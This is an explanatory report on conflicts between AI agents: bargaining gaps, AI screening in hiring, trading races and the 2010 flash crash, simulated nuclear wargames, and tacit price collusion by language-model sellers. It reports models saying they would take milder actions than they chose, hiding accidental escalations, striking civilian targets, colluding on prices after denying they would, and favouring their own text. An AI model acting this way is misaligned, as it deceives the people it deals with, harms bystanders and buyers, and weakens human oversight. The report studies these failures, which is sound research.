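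*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among six models available in late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents as buyer and seller, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet was strong as a seller and weak as a buyer. Opening offers had a large influence on the final price. When Gemini 2.5 Pro bargained with a copy of itself, the correlation between the two was 0.91, where 1 would mean that a higher opening offer always came with a higher final price.

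An agent that knows more about the other side does not necessarily negotiate better. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their opponents valued. The agents understood this information but did not reliably get better deals, and the final agreements still depended heavily on the opening offers.

Better models have greatly reduced the most obvious failures, but people with weaker agents still tend to get smaller shares. Nobody has run the same test on several generations of models to see whether this gap is shrinking, and developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments.

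### What the absent principal cannot see

One employee's agent in Project Deal bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake he could recognise as soon as he saw the board. A low price is much harder to recognise. In an ordinary market, the owner of the folding bike would have known only that it sold for $38. Anthropic knew it could have sold for $65 because it had run the same market several times, which an ordinary seller cannot do.

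A user could compare two agents' prices over time, but this would take many purchases. Suppose that prices for similar purchases vary with a standard deviation of $10 and that the weaker agent pays $2.50 more on average. The user would need about 250 purchases with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A retailer whose agent makes thousands of sales a week could run the same test in days and switch to the better model before its customers have any evidence that theirs is worse.

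Published test scores may not help the user choose an agent. Ríos and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have similar scores on general benchmarks but performed very differently in negotiations. An independent tester could measure bargaining directly, but Liang and Xu's results suggest that a model's ranking would depend on its opponent and on whether it was buying or selling.

Companies also have more opportunity to find the right settings. Liang and Xu gave both agents figures for how much value each side would lose with every extra round of bargaining. Those figures accounted for 90% of the variation in profit shares that the design could explain. Whoever sets up an agent can choose a figure that differs from the actual loss from waiting. A company can try different values over thousands of contracts. Someone who sets up a shopping agent in ten minutes probably doesn't know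 that the setting matters, and may ask for an aggressive tone instead.

If the user had to approve each deal, she could refuse a second snowboard. But if the agent brought her an offer of $38 for the bike and her minimum was $30, she would have no obvious reason to refuse.

A person who bargains for herself might do worse than one with a weaker agent. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhu and others in which more than 200 people could use AI either as an adviser or as a delegate that acted for them. They preferred the adviser, which left them in control, but got better results from the delegate.

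### AI on both sides of a job application

Job applicants use AI to write CVs and cover letters, and employers use AI to rank them. An employer can interview only a few people, so if its software favours one applicant's writing, another applicant who had no part in the exchange between the two tools loses an interview place.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common and had several models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the CV. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the one it judged stronger. After controlling for measurable aspects of writing quality, the researchers found that larger models picked their own summary more often than the human one, by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o, at 82 points, would pick its own about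 91 times out of 100 if the two were equally good.

The team also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. Applicants in sales and accounting gained the most.

The evidence that models prefer their own writing to another model's is much weaker. After the same controls, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Applicants may therefore gain more from using any good AI tool than from guessing which one the employer uses. The models in the main comparison also had only the summaries, while real screening software would normally have the whole application.

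Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, compared how AI models score applications with and without the candidate's CV. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of them also scored the applications from 1 to 10. When they saw only the letter, they gave letters by the most favored model an average of 0.45 points more than letters by its rivals. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Letters by two small models that applicants can run for free on a laptop ranked last in both cases.

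A small difference in score can still keep someone from getting an interview. In the worst pairing of models, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates fell behind weaker ones only because of which model wrote their letters. "Strong" here means that the text of a candidate's CV closely matched the job advertisement, which is only a rough measure of whether they can do the job.

Employers can reduce the bias fairly easily. Xu and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% by telling it to ignore whether a person or a machine had written the text. Having two small models vote alongside it lowered the bias to 30%. Employers have their own reason to do this, because they also lose when their software passes over a good candidate. But they may not know they have a problem, since they never see how the people they rejected would have done.

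AI can also make applications less informative. A carefully tailored letter used to take effort, so an employer could learn something about the applicant from it. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, which found that widespread use of AI had removed much of this information and that clients hired high-ability workers 19% less often as a result. A capable applicant who writes every letter herself can lose out even if the employer has no screening software.

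Rejected applicants rarely know what an employer's software did with their applications. This has become an issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a company that sells hiring software. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

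More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. They must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company asked the court to break up this group, arguing that there is no evidence the features were used on the overwhelming majority of them. Workday also opposed a wider class action that could include millions of applicants. Workday may be right about many of them, but applicants can't tell whether software ranked them, because all they get is a rejection or no reply.

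Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. People who join a lawsuit about rejections are likely to report rejections from both groups, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of rejection rates among all applicants would be. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The case concerns race, sex, age and disability, so even if the plaintiffs win, the ruling may do little for someone who lost an interview because she used the wrong chatbot or none.

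### A weak agent or none at all

Most of these experiments compare weak agents with strong ones, but many people have never had anyone to bargain for them. For them, a cheap agent might be a large improvement. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, even GPT-3.5 got an average of 3% off the retail price when buying from a strong seller. That is half the discount a strong buyer got, but a shopper who pays the listed price gets none. However, the average covers only successful negotiations, not deadlocks.

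Agents may also help people who could bargain but would rather not. One employee in Project Deal did not want his colleagues to think of him as a haggler. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for a service like this. But the experiment had no market in which employees bargained for themselves, so it cannot show whether agents got them better deals than they would have gotten on their own.

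Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and others, which found that software that helped people write their CVs also improved the writing and increased hiring. This could particularly help people who are good at a job but bad at describing it. If the number of jobs is fixed, though, some of those gains come at the expense of other applicants. Pagan and colleagues report that Wiles and Horton found more applications but no better matches in a market where both sides had generative AI. Tools that help patients appeal can more easily help people without displacing others, because one patient's successful appeal does not prevent another's.

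Both sides could also share an agent. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* puts one model in a neutral role, where it must work out each side's interests from a short conversation. Neither side would then lose because the other had a better model, but both would have to trust whoever ran the shared one. The paper cites an objection by Khan and Pozen that a profit-making platform cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders.

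Cheap agents could also raise prices for people who don't use them. Suppose a shop needs to earn an average of $100 per sale. If everyone pays the listed price, it can charge $100. If half its customers have agents that get 10% off, it has to raise the listed price to about $105, so customers with agents pay about $95 and the rest pay $105. If everyone then gets an agent, the listed price rises to about $111 and they all pay $100 again. Competition might stop the shop from raising its prices, in which case the discounts would come out of its profits.

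## Automated conflict in financial markets and military crises

Some automated conflicts leave people no chance to step in. A shopper whose agent pays too much can switch it off after the first bad purchase, but in electronic trading, a conflict between rival programs can be over before a person could react. People can also give up the chance to step in by handing every decision to AI agents, even if each decision takes minutes. The clearest examples are simulated nuclear crises in which AI models play the leaders on both sides.

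### The race to trade on stale prices

Stock markets depend on *market makers*, firms that post prices at which they will buy or sell an investment at any time. They earn the *spread*, the gap between their buying and selling prices. Their main worry is a *stale price*, one that news has made wrong but that they have not yet withdrawn. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) analyses what happens when prices go stale and who pays for it.

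They studied two investments that follow the same index of 500 large American companies. One is a futures contract traded in Chicago, and the other is a fund traded in New York. With invented prices, a race between trading firms goes like this:

1. A market maker in New York offers to buy the fund at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01.
2. The future jumps in Chicago, which means the fund is now worth $100.10.
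3. The market maker's software sends a message to withdraw its offer. At the same moment, nine other firms' software sends orders to buy at $100.01.
4. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker has one chance in ten of being first.
5. If it loses, another firm buys for $100.01 something worth $100.10, and gains 9 cents a share at the market maker's expense.

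All ten firms in this race saw the same public price at the same time, and none had inside information, but the exchange has to process one message first.

The market maker recovers its losses through the spread, which it charges to everyone, including a pension fund that is simply investing its members' contributions. In the model, the spread *s* settles where

λ_invest × s/2 = λ_jump × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)

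The left side is what the market maker earns from ordinary investors, who arrive at the rate λ_invest and each pay half the spread. On the right, λ_jump is how often the value jumps and J is the size of the jump. The other two terms are the chance that a jump is large enough to be worth racing for and the average gain when it is. If every jump is 10 cents and nine investors trade for each jump, half the spread is 1 cent, so the nine investors pay 9 cents in total, which equals the value of winning the race.

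The equation does not include reaction time, so if every firm becomes twice as fast, the race takes half as long and investors pay the same. This fits the data for the real pair, where the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms kept buying speed anyway, because a slow firm wins nothing. One company spent about $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. The trading firms could all gain by agreeing to stop, so this is a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, and investors help to pay for it.

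Ordinary market records show only completed trades, so they identify the winner of a race to trade but not the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message over 43 trading days in 2015, including the orders and cancellations that arrived too late. They found about one race a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

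Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act as a tax of about 0.005% on trading. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays only about 50 pence, but the total across the world's stock markets is around $5 billion a year, if the results from one exchange are extended to all the others. Removing the races would lower investors' trading costs by 17%. Automation has still made trading cheaper overall. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading had narrowed the spread on large New York stocks.

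No human could supervise a race that lasts a hundred-thousandth of a second. Budish and colleagues propose changing the rules instead, by having exchanges collect orders and match them at a single price at regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second. In the invented race, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw its offer. If it did not, the nine rivals would have to bid against one another, raising the price to about $100.10. This would protect the pension fund without requiring a person to oversee the trades.

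### The crash of 6 May 2010

Everyone loses a little to the races all day. Interacting programs can also fail suddenly, as they did in the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010. The staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that September. All times are p.m. in New York.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
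| 2:32 | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the index, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | High-frequency traders, which have bought many of the contracts, begin to sell them too |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and end up with only about 200 more than they started with |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's software stops trading in the future for five seconds |
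| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and then starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from their level at 2:40 |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

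People lost control in both ways here. In the worst 15 seconds, events moved too quickly for anyone to follow. But the sale lasted 20 minutes, and someone at the fund company could have stopped it if the company had not left it entirely to a rule that ignored the price.

The report's account is incomplete. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. In a 2017 study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse.

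SIPRI puts the cost of the crash at about $1 trillion. That is roughly how much value the market had lost at its lowest point, and most of it came back within minutes. The lasting losses fell on people who traded while prices were down, many of them small investors with standing orders to sell if a price dropped. The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from the earlier level, so a sale at half price would stand.

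Regulators responded by adding more trading pauses. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares halted for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, a newer system has kept each share's price within a moving band and halted trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Trading across the whole market also stops if the market index falls 7%, 13% or 20%, as happened four times in March 2020.

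A trading pause gives people time to assess what is happening, but it also stops anyone who needs to sell from doing so. On 24 August 2015, the limit up-limit down system, introduced after the 2010 flash crash, halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 US shares and funds, and some investors could not tell what their funds were worth. The five-second pause in E-mini S&P 500 futures during the 2010 crash worked partly because one exchange controlled all trading in the contract and had written the rule in advance.

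### Language models as traders

Chatbots are far too slow for races that last millionths of a second, so they are more likely to choose what to buy and leave the timing to other software, as the fund company did in 2010. Research on how they would behave is recent and comes mostly from laboratories.

Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market in which language models traded with one another. The models kept to the strategies in their instructions, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira warns that similar instructions could make many agents trade the same way at once. Human traders also follow strategies, but thousands of them do not usually share one set of instructions or one model. When agents do, they can all act at once, as the copies of Claude that flooded a job queue did.

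*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, is more reassuring. It repeats, with AI models, classic experiments in which each trader has some private information and can see what others have done. People often copy the crowd in these experiments, but the models relied more on their own information, which should make bubbles less likely. They did follow the crowd when their instructions steered them towards maximising profit. Neither study shows how agents would behave with real money in a falling market.

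### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Nobody can undo the worst outcomes of a military crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) studied how AI models might behave in such a crisis by having eight copies of a model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, now several generations old. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, most of them even when the simulation began without a conflict. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

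In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games between two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose the one it would really take, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that Payne had ranked with numbers the models could not see.

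| Rank | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to where they were before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from one military target to a wider campaign |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
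| 1000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The best-known figure is 95%, but accounts differ on what it measures. In *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), King's College London uses it for threats in the headline and for the use of battlefield nuclear weapons further down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reports it as the share of games in which at least one side used nuclear weapons. Payne's paper reports 95% for both threats and use. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and at least one side did in every game. What the paper calls tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95% of games, and threats against cities occurred in 76%.

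The second figure may be too high because it counts every action ranked 450 or above, including the two threats at 850 and 950, in which no weapon is fired. A game in which a model went straight to threatening cities would therefore count as nuclear use.

Accounts also differ on how often opponents backed down. The paper reports that they did so 25% of the time after any nuclear-level action, a category that includes warnings, and 18% of the time after actions ranked 450 or above. An appendix puts the second figure at 14% (4 of 28 cases). Payne's essay about the study, *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), misapplies the 25% to responses to tactical weapons, and Axios misapplies it to responses to nuclear use. On any of these figures, most opponents held firm or escalated. To judge whether the threats made things worse, one would also need to know how often opponents backed down after a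 conventional move.

Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they chose was returning forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9% of choices.

### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline would win. All but one of these ended because one side gained a decisive lead, and half were over well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it showed restraint while its opponent advanced. With a deadline, it won six of eight. It reached rank 450 in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

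Time pressure may not explain all of this, since the games with deadlines also had more alarming plots. In one, each leader was told that the enemy was about to launch and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation." Still, a safety test using only the open-ended games would have made GPT-5.2 look reliably cautious.

In the simulation, each nuclear-level action also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions included a suggestion to consider telling the opponent, but no model did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Knowledge that an escalation was accidental is a dangerous example of the private information in Fearon's model. An honest message might not have helped here, though, because the models already had reason to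 distrust each other's announcements. Of Claude's actions in the middle of the ladder, 70% were more aggressive than it had announced.

These games all moved slowly enough for a person to follow. Someone could have read each model's reasoning, noticed the accident and telephoned the other side. Payne included no such person in the design, to see what the models would do alone.

### What such games can show

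In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating these simulations as wargames. Armed forces use wargames to learn how people reason under pressure, and the discussion with the players afterwards is often the most useful part. A game without human players provides information about AI models but very little about how a crisis between human leaders would go.

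Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts rarely appear in the text that models learn from. Little has been written, either, on how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about this, partly so that future models can learn from it. They would rather use AI to write scenarios and analyse players' discussions.

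The rules of Payne's game offer a simpler explanation. Whichever side chooses the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins outright. A concession therefore gives up territory unless the opponent makes an equal or larger one. The background stories also discourage concessions, for instance with warnings that allies would defect if a side backed down. A model that never conceded may have understood the game well. Payne considers other explanations, including that training has taught models how to escalate but not how to give in, but the games cannot separate these from the effect of the rules.

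Payne argues that researchers can use models to simulate thousands of crises that nobody could stage with people. Before the models can stand in for human leaders, though, researchers must check where they reason like humans and where they do not. He also thinks the models' behavior matters in itself. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios, but models already advise human strategists. Axios reports that the American military used Claude during the raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

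The critics Panda and Reddie largely agree with Payne that the games reveal something about the models, but what they reveal changes a lot with the test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game, with the option of destroying an opponent that could not retaliate. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, as did Payne's.

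| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: game without a deadline | 17% of games reached rank 450 or above |
| Payne: game with a deadline | 100% of games reached rank 450 or above |
| Touchent: one move, with instructions to win | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |

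These rates are not directly comparable, because a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, while a single question gives it only one. Still, no simple statement about how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons fits all of them. In the two tests with the highest rates, the model was told, in effect, that it would lose or fall short unless it won on the game's terms.

A model can also answer the same question differently when asked again. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs of a prompt only 43% of the time. For about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once would have no sign that a second answer might differ.

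Users may be able to reduce models' tendency to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) demonstrates two simple, non-technical ways to control it in a wargame. But if a small change by the user can reduce escalation, a less careful user could presumably increase it just as easily.

### Whether civilians entered the reasoning

Payne's game scores the models on territory and military strength. The people who live in the two countries are bystanders, and their deaths do not affect who wins. Payne writes in his essay that the instructions reminded the models how devastating nuclear war would be, but he saw little sign of horror in what they wrote.

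Some of the models' reasoning mentioned civilians. Gemini threatened a full launch against the other side's "population centers" to make it stop. In one game, GPT-5.2 tried to spare civilians by choosing a campaign of battlefield strikes, "explicitly avoiding population centers", but an accident turned this into an attack on the capital and other cities. Concern for civilians had influenced the model's choice of targets, but it had still picked an option that could kill them if one accident happened.

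Touchent's experiment tests more directly whether models think of civilians without a reminder, because the instructions never mention civilians. In one scenario, where the model's side is already winning and has no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 runs in English. It launched in 1 of the 13 runs (8%) where its reasoning used words such as "civilians", "moral" or "excessive", and in 11 of the other 17 (65%).

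This does not prove that thinking about civilians caused the restraint. The model produces its reasons and its choice together, and Touchent compiled the word list after reading the answers. The list also includes words about excessive force, which can express a purely strategic judgement. Moral language did not always accompany restraint, either. In a scenario where its side was losing, the same model described the question as "moral, not strategic" and launched anyway.

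The language of the reasoning also made a large difference. With Japanese instructions, Claude Sonnet never launched in the scenario it was already winning. In a separate test with English instructions, telling it to reason in Japanese cut its launch rate from 93% to 37%. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. GPT-5.2, reasoning in Japanese, noted that the game did not penalize a launch and concluded that launching was the best move. That was correct within the game, because its designer had left the victims out of the score, much as a hospital might leave patients' waiting time out of its billing agent's targets.

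Civilians also fare badly in simulated conventional wars. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulated 90 crises in which models could choose among 30 actions. Five of these were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Attacking such targets breaks the *principle of distinction*, the rule in the law of war that forces may attack only military objectives.

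| Model | Share of simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each type of strike, using a few similar past attacks. The expected toll of a strike on civilian or shared infrastructure rose from about 17 deaths in the first four turns to 28 in the last five. The estimates are rough, and Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many kinds of attack may have encouraged the models to attack. All three models are also now old. But a rising toll is a problem for anyone who plans to check a model's first few suggestions and then let it act without review.

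### Human control of military decisions

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their list leaves out Israel and North Korea. By Baum and Laux's test, such a promise makes the leader a gate, because no launch can happen without her. The promise does not cover the software that helps decide which options she is shown.

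Such software is already in development. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American project to have AI agents draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames, with human oversight. A commander who chooses among three plans takes part in the decision, but she sees only what the software gives her, much like the insurer's doctor who sees only a summary. If the software never drafts a plan that includes a concession, she may not notice the omission.

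Armed forces want these tools largely because they are fast. Supporters argue that the side that observes, decides and acts sooner has the advantage. If both sides reason this way, they could both spend money on speed without gaining an advantage, as the trading firms did, and leave everyone less time to think. SIPRI calls for human oversight and agreed ways to manage escalation when states use agents for cyberattack and defence. Two states in a crisis would have to agree on any pause, preferably beforehand, whereas a stock exchange can impose one on everyone who trades there.

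International talks have concentrated on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a text. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia among those opposed, to hold additional consultations in New York. A treaty on such weapons might protect civilians from a drone that picks its own targets, but it would not necessarily apply to a model that recommends the same targets to an officer.

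The United States and China have addressed the question directly, but in vague terms. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of their meeting. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two years later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but did not mention military decisions in particular (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

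Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. It may also be weaker, because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision whether or not she controls it. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to a stricter reading.

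## When agents settle a dispute at others' expense

An agreement between rival sellers can harm people who have no part in it, whereas an agreement between rivals in a military crisis usually protects them. Buyers pay less because sellers compete, so software that helps sellers stop competing costs buyers money, even though it ends a contest that was hurting the sellers.

### What buyers lose when sellers stop competing

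Many experiments on pricing software use versions of the same simple market. Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 a unit to make. In each round, each of 100 people buys from one seller, the other or neither. A seller that cuts its price wins some customers from its rival and some who would otherwise have bought nothing.

If each seller chooses the price that is best for itself, given the other's price, both end up at about $1.47. The price that maximises their combined profit is about $1.93.

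| | Competitive price | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.47 | $1.93 |
| Units sold by both sellers | 94 | 73 |
| Profit of each seller | $22.30 | $33.70 |
| Buyers' surplus (what the goods are worth to them, minus what they pay) | $71.50 | $32.70 |

At the higher price, buyers lose about $39 a round. They pay about $33 of this as an extra 45 cents on each of the 73 units they still buy. The other $6 is lost by the 21 people who would have bought at $1.47 and now go without. The sellers together gain only $23, because they lose the profit on those 21 sales.

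Either seller could earn even more by undercutting the other. If one drops its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.93, it earns about $41 that round instead of $34, and its rival earns $20. This temptation to break an agreement protects the buyers here, though in Fearon's model of war it can ruin a settlement.

A seller can remove the temptation to cut prices by punishing cuts. If it responds to a cut by charging $1.47 in the next round, and both sellers earn $22 for that round, the seller that cut its price first loses $11 after gaining $7. If both sellers expect this, neither has a reason to cut its price, and they never need to discuss it.

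### How simple algorithms learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that software can learn this strategy by trial and error. They used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price after each recent history of prices. After every round, it updates one entry in the table:

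new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *s* is the recent history, *a* is the price the program chose and π is the profit it made. The last term is the highest estimated profit from the new situation *s′*, and δ is the weight on future profit. The learning rate α sets how much a new result changes the estimate. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. Because the history includes the rival's prices, the program can learn that a price cut now leads to lower profits later.

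The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive price and somewhat below the price that would maximize their joint profit. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both gradually returned to the earlier level. They colluded less with three or four sellers than with two, but still substantially.

To compare markets, Calvano and colleagues use an index of how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers achieve:

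Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

The sellers' average profit is π̄, their competitive profit is π_N and their profit at the joint-profit price is π_M. In the example, an average profit of $28 gives an index of 0.5.

For economists, collusion requires some scheme of reward and punishment that makes high prices worth keeping, so Calvano and colleagues do not count high prices alone as collusion. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, algorithms with no memory also restricted output, although they could not have punished anyone, probably because they had failed to learn the best strategy.

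The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn such a scheme. A shop that changed its prices once an hour would need almost 23 years to complete 200,000 rounds. It was therefore doubtful that real sellers would use such programs, or that the programs would collude before a competitor learned to exploit them.

### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained, so they don't have this problem. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the two-seller market for 300 rounds. Each copy had to maximise its user's long-run profit. It saw past prices and wrote short plans for its next turn, but nobody told it that its rival was also software.

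The team tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that a seller with a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. They were higher with the first, and the sellers' total profit came close to the maximum. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without thinking about collusion, and customers would pay higher prices as a result.

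The agents may have set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents, on a product that cost $1. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Plans to avoid a price war can therefore raise prices, but the agents rarely mentioned price wars.

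Actual retaliation was mild. In the runs with the higher prices, when the rival's last price was 10 cents lower, the agent's next price averaged only about 1 cent lower. A punishment that small would hardly deter a determined rival. But the figure describes everyday price changes, and the agents might have responded more strongly to a large, deliberate cut.

The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Asking the model beforehand would not have given any warning, because when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

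Real competitors may well buy pricing tools built on different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested such mixtures in a market with four sellers, where the competitive price is $1.33 and the joint-profit price is $2.05. Lee ran every combination 20 times for 200 rounds each, using each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. The table gives six of the 11 combinations.

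| Models that set the four prices | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 |

The GPT sellers made less profit than competing sellers would have, because prices in most of their markets drifted so high that customers left. A regulator who looked only at the profit index would mistake this for fierce competition, even though buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged.

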